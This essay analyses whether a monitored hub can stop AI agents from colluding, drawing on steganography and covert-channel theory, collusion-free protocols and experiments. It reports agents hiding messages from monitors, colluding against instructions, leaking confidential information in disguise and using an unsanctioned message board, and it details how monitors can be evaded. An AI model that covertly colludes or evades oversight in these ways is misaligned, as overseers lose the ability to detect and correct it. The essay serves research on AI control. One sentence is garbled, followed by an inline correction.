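# Restricting Who Can Talk to Whom: Can a Monitored Hub Prevent Collusion Among AI Agents?

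## What a communication topology is and why one might restrict it

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on a job together. Each agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal. It searches, runs code, and edits files, choosing each action based on the results of the last. Developers split a job among several agents so that parts of the work can happen at the same time, no single agent has to keep track of the whole job, and the others may still succeed if one fails. An overseer, either a person or a system acting for that person, monitors the agents and can correct or stop them.

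Developers build such a group so that its agents can cooperate. Collusion is cooperation in which some of the agents, called the coalition, coordinate toward an aim that the overseer did not set and would reject. An obvious way to try to prevent it is to forbid direct contact between agents and send every message through one monitored point. Whether this works is partly an open question, and agents that cannot talk freely may do the job worse.

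### Wanted and unwanted cooperation

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination and conflict are failures to cooperate, whereas in collusion the cooperation itself does the damage. In the textbook case, firms secretly fix prices at their customers' expense. Each firm has a motive to compete, but all of them gain by not competing. AI agents whose interests already agree can also collude, if they jointly want something their overseer would refuse.

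Collusion matters for safety because many schemes for controlling advanced AI use one AI system to test, criticize or supervise another. Hammond and colleagues point out that these schemes depend on the systems having different objectives, and that collusion undermines them immediately.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, turn the idea into a quantity. Take a coalition $S$ of at least two agents. Let $F_n$ be the score on the job that the overseer set, and $x^\star$ the choices the team makes when it works normally. Now let the coalition make its own choices, $\tilde{x}_S$, while everyone else carries on with some baseline behavior, $\bar{x}_{-S}$. For a threshold $\Delta > 0$, the coalition is $\Delta$-collusive if

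$$F_n(x^\star) - F_n(\tilde{x}_S, \bar{x}_{-S}) \ge \Delta.$$

The left-hand side is a regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the score obtained. The score under normal operation substitutes for the best achievable score, since nobody can guarantee finding the true optimum. If a team usually scores 100 and a pair of colluding agents lowers that to 85, the regret is 15. The definition also covers partial collusion. An agent can put a weight $\lambda$ on the coalition's aim and $1-\lambda$ on the team's, so a coalition member may do most of its assigned work honestly.

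Two agents can lower the team's score as much by making mistakes as by colluding, so a drop in the score doesn't show which happened. That is one reason to read the agents' conversations as well, as Nakamura and colleagues do. A coalition might also pursue something that the overseer would strongly object to but that the score does not measure, in which case its regret would be zero.

### Complete, chain and star

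A communication topology specifies which agents are allowed to send messages to which others. *Topology Matters* (2025), a study of memory leakage between agents, represents it as a graph in which the nodes are agents and a link from one agent to another means the second observes the first's output.

In a complete topology, every agent can message every other. In a chain, the agents are arranged in sequence, and in the version used in *Corrupting Ties* (2026), each sees only the decision and justification of the agent just before it. In a star, every agent can message only a central hub. The hub may be a plain program that handles messages or an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) describes the orchestrator version, in which specialists take instructions from the hub, return results to it, and never communicate directly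 with each other. *MESA* (2026), a study of which channels in such systems most need protection, lists hub-and-spoke and chain among the patterns that recur in deployed frameworks.

With ten nodes, the complete pattern has 45 links, because each node pairs with nine others and the resulting 90 counts every link twice. The general formula for $n$ nodes is $n(n-1)/2$. The star has $n-1 = 9$ links, one between the hub and each of the other nodes.

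| Ten nodes | Complete | Chain | Star |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Links | 45 | 9 | 9 |
| Longest distance between two nodes | 1 step | 9 steps | 2 steps |
| Average distance | 1 step | 3.7 steps | 1.8 steps |
| Most pairs that any one node stands between | 0 | 20 | 36 |

The difference in link count grows with the group. A hundred nodes need 4,950 links in the complete pattern and 99 in the star. But the bottom row of the table matters more for oversight. A monitor is a program, model or person that inspects messages or actions for collusion. In the complete pattern, a monitor at any one node sees only that node's own conversations. The chain has as few links as the star, but its best-placed node stands between only 20 pairs. The star's hub stands between all 36 pairs of outer agents and is itself a member of the other nine pairs.

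However, any two outer agents in the star are still only two steps apart. If the hub passes everything on, each of the 36 pairs can still exchange whatever it could before, with one extra step, so the star changes who sees the messages but not who can reach whom. *Topology Matters* describes its plain star this way, as a pattern that routes all traffic between outer agents through the hub.

### Blocking, relaying and rewriting

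What a star does therefore depends on what its hub does with a message from one outer agent that is bound for another.

A blocking hub drops the message. Full isolation is the extreme case, and it is common. OpenAI, for example, intends its agents to stay isolated from one another in most of its training and evaluation settings. Strict blocking is hard to combine with teamwork, because a hub blocks completely only if nothing that agent B receives depends on what agent A sent. An orchestrator breaks this condition when it reads A's results and then writes instructions for B, and this kind of work is most of its job.

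A relaying hub delivers each message word for word and keeps a copy. This gives the monitor a complete record, which may give the agents a reason to behave if they know about it. However, the hub does not stop a message whose real meaning the monitor misses.

A rewriting hub delivers a paraphrase or summary of each message, to keep the content but remove incidental wording in which an agent might have hidden something else. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists paraphrasing among the countermeasures worth studying, as a way to reduce the channel's entropy, which is roughly the number of distinguishable things a sender could get across. Rewriting loses some detail, and the developer has to trust whatever does it.

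Real products mix these topologies. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a manual page for the company's coding tool, describes two ways to run several agents. In the first, a main agent starts helpers called subagents, which each do a piece of work and return a summary to it. This is close to a star with a rewriting hub, except that the helpers write the summaries. In the second, members of an "agent team" message each other directly, as in a complete topology, and also share a task list. But subagents can also message each other if the main agent has named them. If the user has turned on the team feature, a subagent that the main agent names starts as a team member. A team can therefore form without anyone asking for one, so developers who believe their system is a star have reason to check.

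### Drexler's argument and the reply to it

The hope that structure could prevent collusion is older than language-model agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, held that anyone who can't accomplish a goal safely with one AI shouldn't expect to do it safely with two or more. Paul Christiano's 2015 essay *On heterogeneous objectives* quotes this maxim and rejects it. Eric Drexler then made the optimistic case at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and he restated it as a standalone argument in 2022.

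Drexler imagines a set of untrusted question-answering systems, possibly far more capable than any person. Some propose answers and others look for faults in them. The overseer can get reliable answers from these systems if the fault-finders do their work, but not if all the systems agree to deceive. Drexler claims that such agreement is difficult and that a designer can make it harder. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, his restatement for a wider audience, he asks what would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested system.

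Collusion is easiest among a few similar actors who can talk freely, meet repeatedly, observe one another's moves, know that these conditions hold, and still profit if one of them drops out. A designer who wants to prevent it tries to reverse as many of these conditions as possible. The designer can use many systems with different histories and opposed tasks, limit communication between them, make their decisions one-off, and give them little shared knowledge of their situation. The designer can also arrange the tasks so that a single defector spoils the scheme. Drexler adds that much of this is ordinary good engineering, since people who want sound answers already use several different systems and independent critics.

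Constrained communication is only one item on that list, and the argument never relied on it alone. A star limits communication but leaves the other conditions unchanged. If the agents are all copies of one model, for example, connecting them through a hub doesn't make them any more diverse. This is a realistic case, because every member of one of Anthropic's coding teams runs on the same model as the team's lead unless a user or a setting picks another. The argument is also only that some arrangements defeat collusion. That is a fair answer to people who said none could, but it is much less help to a developer who wants to know whether a particular arrangement will prevent it.

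The direct reply, in 2022, was that AI systems can agree without communicating. Suppose there are twenty systems, each much smarter than the overseer, and all of them do better by cooperating than by betraying one another. It is then rash to count on betrayal, because each system can work out how the others probably reason, and cooperate if they seem likely enough to do the same, without sending a message through the hub. The overseer can't join the pact because the overseer can't predict the systems that well. Giving the systems different goals doesn't break the pact unless the goals are almost exact opposites, since two systems with merely different goals would both rather divide the winnings than be shut down. On this view, nobody can train goals precisely enough to guarantee opposites. According to the reply, weaker systems might still not cooperate with one another, but it is unclear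 what good they would do once stronger ones arrived.

Drexler answered that dismissing a family of approaches requires something like a theorem, and that the "weak" systems could do bounded work in design, planning and mock attacks that would strengthen the world's defenses in time. Some sympathetic critics raised more practical doubts, arguing that narrow channels are hard to enforce on models that operate over the internet, and that models trained on similar text share a great deal of knowledge before anyone connects them. They worried most about copies of a single model. Drexler agreed that copies need careful handling, but argued that constrained communication still rules out coordination that requires *new* shared knowledge.

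That last point seems to me-free reasoning the most useful thing in the exchange for anyone designing a hub.

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled and should read: "That last point is the most useful thing in the exchange for anyone designing a hub."]

Two copies of an AI system might settle on the same general policy without communicating. But they cannot both act on a fact that only one has learned, such as what the overseer asked it, unless that fact is somehow passed to the other. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which kind of system is being discussed. The reply concerns systems with far-reaching goals and a remarkable ability to predict each other, and Drexler doubts that capable systems have to be like that.

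Hammond and colleagues treat the dispute as an empirical question. They cite Drexler's view that restrictions on channels, architectures, training data and objectives will make collusion straightforward to avoid, and note that very few studies had tested how well safety schemes withstand collusion. A Foresight Institute working group, with Hammond among the presenters, identified private channels and persistent identity as design features that affect how easily agents collude. It also warned that countermeasures could disrupt desirable cooperation. The question is still open, and the Cooperative AI Foundation includes tools for detecting unanticipated coordination between agents in its funding priorities, *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*.

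### Three routes past a hub

Agents could still coordinate through a hub by hiding information in permitted messages that look ordinary, which is called steganography. A hub that only relays messages would deliver the hidden information too. A hub that rewrites them may destroy it, but *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* warns that advanced forms of steganography might survive paraphrasing if the secret is in a text's meaning rather than its wording. It may then be impossible to limit steganography without limiting communication or making the agents more predictable, and either could make them less useful.

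Agents could also go around the message system. A covert channel passes information through something not meant for communication, and any shared resource that one agent can change and another can observe could serve as one. The type of hub makes no difference in this case, because the information never passes through the hub. In the incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, for example, METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

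Agents could also coordinate tacitly, acting in concert without exchanging messages. Two firms, for example, may keep prices high because each expects the other to. Hammond and colleagues note that two decisions can become correlated through explicit communication or through a common cause. Shared training is a common cause for agents that run on the same model, and no arrangement of links between them removes it.

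## What theory says a monitored hub can stop

The theory of monitored hubs is decades older than language-model agents, and much of it starts from a thought experiment in *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984). Two inmates want to plan an escape but can write to each other only through the warden. If the warden sees anything that looks like a code, both go into solitary confinement. Encryption doesn't help them, because it hides a secret message's meaning but not its existence.

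Simmons found that prisoners can hide a channel in the bits that authenticate their letters. Suppose the warden approves a format that lets each prisoner attach $r$ bits of authentication to a letter, so that the other can check who wrote it. As Simmons later summarized the result in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, the prisoners can use $l$ of those bits for hidden content instead. The open letter stays the same, protection against forgery falls to $r-l$ bits, and noticing the hidden channel can be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher. With 20 bits of authentication, a forger's chance of success is about one in a million. If the prisoners divert 8 of those bits, they can hide 8 bits of content in each letter, and the forger's chance rises to one in 4,096.

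A passive warden reads each letter and delivers it unchanged, as a relaying hub does. An active warden alters letters whether or not they look suspicious, as a rewriting hub does. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn write in *Provably Secure Steganography* that postal censors in the Second World War sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences or paragraphs at random, in case they hid a message. Censors also rephrased telegrams. When one changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the reply was "is father dead or deceased?" The new wording kept the meaning, but the recipient had evidently been waiting for a particular word.

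### What a passive warden can detect

A passive warden has to detect hidden messages in order to stop them. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats this as a statistical test. Let $P_C$ be the probability distribution of ordinary messages and $P_S$ the distribution of messages that carry something hidden. Cachin measures hiddenness by the relative entropy between them:

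$$D = \sum_x P_C(x)\,\log_2\frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}.$$

$D$ is zero when the two distributions are identical. In that case any test flags ordinary and message-bearing text equally often, so the warden might as well not read the letters. When $D$ is above zero, it limits how accurate a monitor can be. Write $\alpha$ for the share of ordinary text that the monitor wrongly flags and $\beta$ for the share of message-bearing text that it misses. Every possible test obeys

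$$\alpha\log_2\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}+(1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}\;\le\; D.$$

For a monitor that never raises a false alarm, this reduces to $\beta \ge 2^{-D}$. If $D$ is 0.01 bits per message, such a monitor misses at least 99.3% of the hidden messages when it judges them one at a time. Relative entropy adds up over independent messages, so for a record of 100 messages $D$ is 1 bit and the lowest possible miss rate is 50%, or about 40% if the overseer accepts false alarms 5% of the time. With 1,000 messages, the lowest possible miss rate is below 0.1%. A hub that keeps a complete record can therefore do much better than one that judges each message separately.

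These figures are limits on the best possible monitor. A monitor would have to know both distributions to reach them, and a real one can do far worse. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) applies Cachin's measure to agents and finds the same trade-off, in which a coalition can become harder to detect only by sending less. But an agent's "text" is an open-ended mix of messages, timings and tool actions, which a capable model can reshape as it works. Nobody has reliable data on what is normal for a team doing a job for the first time.

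*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) proposes a measure of steganography meant to work without such a baseline. The measure is the gap between how much a message helps a recipient who can decode the hidden part and how much it helps one who can't. An overseer can then look at both the message and what agents do after reading it. A fair comparison is hard to find, since a recipient may fail to benefit simply because it is less capable.

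Cachin's limits hold for a warden with unlimited computing power. Hopper and colleagues considered a warden with realistic computing power, and proved that secure steganography exists if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they do. In the test that defines security, the warden may first collect any number of ordinary messages. The warden then chooses texts to hide and receives either messages that contain them or ordinary messages of the same length. The scheme is secure if no warden with feasible computing time can tell which kind it received noticeably more reliably than by guessing.

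The proof assumes that the sender and receiver share a secret key, although Hopper and colleagues also describe a public-key version. It also assumes that ordinary messages are somewhat unpredictable, with more than one bit of minimum entropy per block, so every possible block has a probability below one half. Finally, the sender must be able to draw sample messages from the ordinary distribution, returning to the same point in the conversation as often as necessary. Hopper and colleagues call this sampler the weakest point of their constructions, because a person can't produce independent samples on demand. A language model comes much closer, since a program can rerun it from the same point. How well an agent can do the same work unaided while it writes has to be tested separately by experiment.

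Searching every agent's instructions for a shared key may not be enough to expose a covert conversation. According to *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026), Vaikuntanathan and Zamir constructed covert conversations that a passive auditor with limited computing power can't distinguish from honest ones, even if the auditor knows the agents' private contexts. Their result relies on cryptographic assumptions. Some schemes are undetectable even with unlimited computing power, but *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) points out that they place strong demands on what the sender and receiver have arranged beforehand. No passive monitor can therefore guarantee detection, though a particular team's agents may never try to hide anything.

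An active warden, who can change messages, can stop more. Hopper and colleagues note that if the warden may replace every message with a fresh ordinary one, no hidden content survives. If the warden may make only limited changes, hidden content can survive. They prove this for a broad class of limits, but using a general scheme that they consider impractical. A hub in a working team is limited in this way because it can paraphrase a message but must keep its meaning. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* cites earlier work on secret collusion showing that the hidden information that survives ideal paraphrasing is at most the "semantic entropy", the uncertainty about which meaning the sender will choose. If A could reasonably recommend any of four equally good plans, its choice can carry two bits through a perfect paraphraser.

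### Counting the bits

Hidden communication is also limited even when no one detects it, because a message can't carry more hidden bits than its format and purpose leave the sender free to choose. Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, connected this idea to Claude Shannon's theory of communication and measured covert channels by their Shannon capacity, the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably.

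If the hub accepts only 8 fixed replies, such as "done", "failed" and "need more time", each reply carries at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, so 100 replies carry at most 300 bits. If agents can instead write 200 words of free text per message and hide 0.1 bits in each word, a modest rate made up for illustration, each message carries 20 hidden bits and 100 messages carry 2,000.

The figure of 300 is a high estimate of what the coalition can send, because it assumes that all 8 replies would pass as ordinary at any time. If "done" is the usual reply 90% of the time and the other seven share the remaining 10% equally, a sender who wants to match those frequencies can send only about 0.75 bits per reply. If the state of the work determines the reply, the sender can signal only by lying about the work.

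| Format | Hidden bits per message, at most | Over 100 messages | Messages needed to pass a 128-bit key |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 8 fixed replies, all equally ordinary | 3 | 300 | 43 |
| 8 fixed replies, one of them used 90% of the time | 0.75 | 75 | 171 |
| 200 words of free text at 0.1 bits per word | 20 | 2,000 | 7 |

The message format therefore matters as well as the pattern of links. A star in which agents send each other free text can carry more hidden information than a complete topology in which they send only fixed replies. If each of the 45 links in a ten-agent complete topology carried 100 fixed replies, the team could hide at most 13,500 bits. Under the free-text assumption, seven agents who each sent 100 messages through a relaying hub could hide 14,000 bits.

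### Lampson's confinement problem

The bit count covers only the contents of messages, but programs can leak information in other ways. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who wants to run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. The program could leak the data through files, messages or its own memory. Less obviously, it could use the locks that stop two programs from using a file at once, the load it puts on the machine, or the bill for its services. A channel based on machine load is noisy, but Lampson noted that the right encoding gets information through reliably, if slowly, as long as the program has any effect on the load.

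Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical because even innocuous requests to the operating system can leak information. The alternative was to let the customer decide in advance what the program could put into each channel and have the operating system enforce those limits. To hide the program's effect on system load, for example, the operating system might have to slow the program down or generate unnecessary disk activity. Every channel needs some such treatment, but Lampson doubted there was a rigorous way to identify them all in even a moderately complex system.

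Closing every channel can therefore take more resources than preventing the leak justifies. For a customer who can tolerate some leakage, Lampson proposed the less demanding option of limiting the capacity of the covert channels. Restricting the form of the bill, for example, cuts its leak to a few bits or tens of bits, whereas eliminating the leak takes much more drastic measures.

In a team of agents, shared folders, task lists and usage quotas are the equivalents of Lampson's file locks and machine load. OpenAI's 2026 incident shows that agents find such routes.

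A capacity limit gives good protection against the theft of large secrets but much less against a prearranged signal. At 0.75 bits per reply, copying a ten-megabyte file would take more than 100 million replies, but a signal to start a plan that the agents already share takes one bit. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, which restates Lampson's problem for agents that act strategically, gathers evidence for undetectable channels that survive throttling.

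### Protocols that leave no room for collusion

The closest formal match to a monitored hub is in a branch of cryptography concerned with preventing hidden messages without detecting them. Secure multiparty computation lets a group compute a joint result, such as the winner of an auction, without anyone revealing their private input. Its standard proofs assume that all dishonest participants can already talk to each other, and treat them as a single adversary. Such a protocol can make collusion easier, because its messages have to contain randomness, in which participants can hide messages of their own.

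*Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) compares a real protocol with an ideal version of a game. In the ideal version, each player sits in a "Faraday cage" and can communicate only with a trusted party, sending in moves and getting back only what the rules allow. The real protocol is collusion-free if dishonest players who use it can achieve nothing together that they couldn't have achieved from their separate cages. They can still agree on a strategy beforehand, share information afterwards, and signal through the moves of the game itself.

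A card game shows why making every message public isn't enough. The dealer privately shows player 1 three cards, each red or black with equal probability. Players 1, 2 and 3 then take turns publicly guessing the colors of cards 1, 2 and 3, respectively. Suppose the players are in separate cages. If player 1 always guesses correctly, player 2 learns nothing about card 2 from those guesses and is right half the time. Player 1 could instead announce the color of card 2 as the guess for card 1, but would then be right about card 1 only half the time. Either way, players 1 and 2 average 1.5 correct guesses between them.

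Lepinski and colleagues proved that if the dealer is replaced with a cryptographic protocol in which everyone hears every message, two dishonest players can both guess correctly every time. They agree on their random choices beforehand, and since both hear the same traffic, each can work out what a single mastermind controlling both of them would do next. The honest player also hears everything but can't tell that anything is wrong. For this game, no protocol that uses only public messages is collusion-free, which counts against relying on a hub that only relays and records messages.

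They show that a collusion-free protocol exists for any finite game in which all moves are public, if trapdoor permutations exist (a standard cryptographic assumption) and the players can use sealed physical envelopes as well as public messages. The protocol makes all its random choices before the game starts, when the players have no secrets about the game to share. Honest players can't detect a hidden message, so the protocol leaves no room for one. Once the game starts, each player has exactly one acceptable message to send for any given move, and the honest players stop the game if they see anything else.

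Lepinski and colleagues also proved that none of the conditions can be dropped in general. In a game with no fixed length, a player can use legitimate moves to leak, bit by bit, whatever was in a private envelope. When moves are private, others can still see the protocol message that encodes each move, so a player can choose a move for the message it produces. Even a small rule change can matter. Poker has a collusion-free protocol if everyone sees which cards a player exchanges, but not if they see only how many. Even with the protocol's own channel closed, players can still signal through coughs, winks or the precise timing of messages.

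### Putting a mediator in the middle

Sealed envelopes don't work over a network, so *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model* (Alwen, shelat and Visconti, 2008) replaces them with a mediator. Every party communicates only with the mediator, so the network is a star. The mediator adds enough of its own randomness to the messages to mask anything a sender has hidden, whereas Lepinski and colleagues removed randomness from the messages. Alwen and colleagues compare the mediator to Simmons's warden.

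The simplest example uses commitments. A commitment works like a digital sealed envelope. The sender can't change the contents later, and the recipient can't read them until the sender opens it. In an ordinary commitment, the sender picks the random numbers used to seal it and could hide a message in them. In the mediated version, the mediator seals the sender's commitment inside a new one, using its own random numbers, and gives the recipient only the outer one. When it is time to open the commitment, the mediator sends the contents with a zero-knowledge proof that they match the sender's original commitment. The proof reveals nothing else, so the recipient never sees the random numbers the sender chose.

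The 2008 paper covered only commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. A year later, Alwen, Katz and colleagues, in *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, extended the approach to nearly everything. They also state the impossibility result that makes a mediator necessary. If one-way functions exist and parties communicate in the standard way, without a mediator or special physical equipment, no protocol whose messages have any unpredictability can be collusion-free. This follows from the work of Hopper and colleagues, since any unpredictability gives a hidden message somewhere to go. With an honest mediator, by contrast, a collusion-free protocol exists for every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. The construction starts from an ordinary secure protocol and changes who sees its messages:

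1. When it is party A's turn to send a message, A and the mediator compute the message together, in such a way that only the mediator learns it.
2. The mediator seals a separate copy for each of the other parties with fresh randomness, and sends out the sealed copies.
3. If A quits or cheats, the mediator sends out sealed dummies that look the same.
4. At the end, the mediator and each party together compute that party's result, which only that party learns.

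The dummies limit what a party can signal by quitting at a chosen moment. In a protocol with 1,024 rounds, the choice of round carries about 10 bits. The 2008 paper conjectured that some leak of this size was unavoidable. The 2009 construction reduces the leak to one bit, which reveals that somebody quit but not who or when.

The mediator in this theorem doesn't inspect anything for signs of collusion. It doesn't even learn the parties' private inputs, because the underlying protocol keeps them secret from it. It prevents hidden communication by controlling the randomness in everything the parties receive. The guarantee depends on several conditions:

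- **An honest mediator.** If the mediator is dishonest, corrupt parties can communicate freely through it. The protocol still protects the privacy of honest parties and the correctness of their results.
- **No other channel.** Alwen and colleagues give the example of an auction that the Maccabi Health Fund ran in Israel. The fund seated bidding insurers in separate rooms and searched them for phones, and an auctioneer walked from room to room.
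- **An exact specification.** The designer has to say in advance which function the group is computing, and the parties can still communicate whatever its outputs reveal.
- **Identities and keys.** The parties need a trusted directory of public keys, or a mediator that behaves honestly during an initial set-up phase. Otherwise a dishonest mediator could split them into groups without their knowing.
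- **Limited computing power.** The proof assumes that enhanced trapdoor permutations exist and that no party can break them.

Prior agreements are outside the guarantee, as they were for Lepinski and colleagues.

In *Collusion-Preserving Computation* (2012), Alwen, Katz and colleagues found that any communication system that can support such protocols in general must isolate the parties from one another, supply its own randomness, and be programmable, meaning roughly that its behavior depends on the job. A generic relay has none of these properties.

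They also found a weakness in the earlier definition. They built a contrived protocol that is collusion-free when the parties are fully isolated, but that lets two parties with a small outside channel of $\lambda$ bits exchange $2\lambda$ bits. The mediator works like a locker. One party deposits a long message and receives a short code, and anyone who has the code can collect the message. The first party can send the code through the outside channel, but without that channel the other party would have to guess it. Their stronger definition, collusion preservation, rules this out, and they showed how to meet it for a large class of functions. A developer who can't be sure that every side channel is closed needs the stronger guarantee.

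### Free text and loosely specified jobs

The specification condition is the hardest for a team of language-model agents to meet. An auction's function is easy to write down because it takes the bids and returns the winner and the price, but nobody can write down the function for "improve this codebase". A developer could specify "deliver A's text to B", and the theorem would then guarantee that the protocol adds no hidden channel. That guarantee would not be useful, because the specified function already lets A tell B anything that fits in a message.

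Free text also has no exact counterpart to resealing a commitment. The mathematics of commitments defines precisely which sealed copies are equivalent, so the mediator can replace one with another without knowing or changing what is inside. A hub that paraphrases English has to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, which is sometimes easy. Suppose an agent reports ten files that need attention, and their order doesn't matter. The list can be arranged in about 3.6 million ways, enough to hide almost 22 bits, and the hub can remove all of those bits by sorting the list alphabetically. But if the agent picked the ten from forty files and any selection would have seemed reasonable, the selection can carry almost 30 bits, which the hub can't remove without redoing the agent's work.

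Whether the hub is honest depends partly on what kind of hub it is. A program that sorts lists and rejects malformed messages has no aims of its own, and its developer can test it. But if an orchestrator runs on the same model as the agents it supervises, and those agents are inclined to collude, the orchestrator may well be too, in which case the theorem guarantees only privacy and correctness.

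Signaling by quitting is also easier for agents than for the parties in the theorem. When a party quits a cryptographic protocol, the whole computation may fail, and everyone notices. Agents often fail at tasks, and a useful orchestrator responds by giving the task to another agent or changing the plan, which other agents may be able to see. To hide that change, the hub would have to behave as if nothing had gone wrong, which would make it much less useful as an orchestrator.

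The mediated model doesn't prevent agents from following a common policy they bring from shared training, but it supports Drexler's point about new shared knowledge. In the card game, player 2 can't learn the color of card 2 unless that information comes from player 1. An honest mediator can keep the protocol from revealing the color, provided that the rules of the game don't reveal it.

The theorems fit best where agents exchange small, well-defined items such as votes, bids, test results or scores. A developer can sometimes divide a job so that agents send each other only such items and send free text only to the overseer. For example, a reviewer agent could send a programmer agent a list of failed tests in a fixed order and send its written comments to a person. The programmer agent would then not see the reviewer's explanations, which may be what it needs most to fix the code.

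## Experiments on messages hidden inside a monitored channel

In theory, agents can hide messages in almost any traffic that isn't fully predictable. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models can do this, and whether they would. Researchers have mostly tested small groups of agents whose messages are monitored, like those of the outer agents in a star network.

In most experiments, the researchers told the models to hide something, which tests whether they can. In a few, the reward favored hiding, or the models found a code by themselves although their instructions forbade it. Only these few provide much evidence about what agents might do unasked.

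### Hiding messages on request

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) was the first systematic study, and it tested six models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The researchers split the ability to send hidden messages into parts and tested each one. For example, two agents must agree on a code before using it, but they can't discuss it if a monitor reads everything. The researchers therefore asked two copies of a model separately to pick a scheme and checked whether their choices matched. Copies of GPT-4 matched about 56% of the time on a simple scheme and 16% of the time on a complex one. GPT-4 couldn't perform proper encryption unaided, but it could with a tool that runs code.

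In the group test, a sender and a receiver tried to coordinate secretly while an overseer model read their messages. GPT-4 pairs succeeded about 26% of the time. Motwani and colleagues concluded that monitoring and standard security measures would probably contain the risk from models of that generation, but that this ability was improving fast.

Almost all of these tests used explicit prompts, but one case study came closer to unprompted behavior. The researchers gave GPT-4 inside information about companies, told it several times not to share any of it, and had a user ask for investment advice. GPT-4 refused until the researchers also gave it background knowledge that the user had and the overseer seemed to lack. It then passed on the inside information in disguised form. This is a single qualitative case, and the researchers supplied the knowledge that made the disguise possible.

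According to the same study, a monitor can give agents a reason to hide their collusion. Suppose an agent's objective is $J = g + h$, where $g$ is its score on the job and $h$ is a penalty that applies only if the monitor catches it colluding. If honest work earns 10 points, collusion adds 3, and getting caught costs 5, then open collusion earns 8, honest work 10, and undetected collusion 13. An agent that maximizes its score will therefore collude in secret, whether or not it has anything like an intention to deceive. If the monitor catches secret collusion with probability $q$, the expected score is $13 - 5q$, which stays above 10 until $q$ reaches 60%. When a monitor's detection rate is low, agents may therefore learn to hide their collusion rather than stop.

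*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer small models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers told the models to hide a given message in each answer to an ordinary request, which produced 7,200 texts. Earlier studies usually counted an attempt as successful if the recipient recovered the message. This study also used a program that was given each message and searched the text for it.

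The model acting as recipient missed a message that was present in 168 texts. Another 706 texts carried the message in a form the instructions hadn't specified. Gemini wrote 675 of these, Claude 23 and GPT 8. Coincidence is unlikely, because the same search found nothing in 1,500 texts that the researchers paired with unrelated messages.

The models also differed greatly in how well they recovered hidden messages. On 158 texts that all hid their message in the same way, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT 19 and Claude one. Gemini had written 153 of those texts, so its score could reflect general skill or familiarity with its own habits. On a related set of 72 texts, Claude recovered 5 messages at first and 57 after the researchers explained what to look for. An overseer who asks another model to decode a suspicious message therefore learns little when that model fails.

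Recovering a hidden message also doesn't prove that a model read every character. When Tailor and colleagues changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini returned the original message 44 times and the altered one only four times. It was evidently filling in a likely word. A coalition could still pass familiar words this way, but the method would be much less useful for passing a random key.

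Tools make steganography easier for agents. According to *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), frontier agents with reasonable access to tools can use several kinds of steganography, including some that are undetectable in theory. Most working agents have such access.

### Signals that training produced

Mathew, Matthews and colleagues studied how agents could start sending hidden signals without being asked to. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, released in 2024 and presented at the IJCNLP conference in 2025, they optimized agents under a badly specified reward with an overseer present, and the agents developed simple forms of steganography.

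*Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of the experiment in which the weights of the acting models never changed. Separate learner models read batches of labeled attempts and rewrote the instructions that the acting agents followed. A developer who never trains a model could therefore produce hidden signaling by accident, by letting an automated process tune the agents' prompts for a better score. For this to happen, the score has to reward something that the agents can achieve only, or more easily, by getting information past the overseer.

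### Codes that formed against instructions

Dineen and colleagues removed the outside learner as well. Two agents, whose weights and instructions stayed fixed, played a repeated game and started without a shared secret code. The sender worked for a security company and the receiver for its customer. In each round, the sender learned which of four network connections was malicious, and the researchers told it to keep this confidential. It then summarized a public report unrelated to the answer. The receiver read the summary and chose a connection to block, and both agents learned whether the choice was right. A monitor read the public report and each summary, and was told to block anything unsupported, any apparent disclosure, and any coded message.

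The results below are after 60 rounds with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as both receiver and monitor. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and a blocked summary counts as a failure.

| Sender | Receiver's final accuracy | Summaries the monitor let through |
| :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 10% |

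Each figure is an average over ten games. The Opus average combines three games in which a working channel formed with seven in which none did.

Several checks show that the summaries themselves carried the secret. When Dineen and colleagues replaced a summary with one Sol had written for a different connection, the receiver followed the replacement in all 160 tested decisions. When they gave the original summaries to a receiver with no memory of earlier rounds, its accuracy dropped to 26%.

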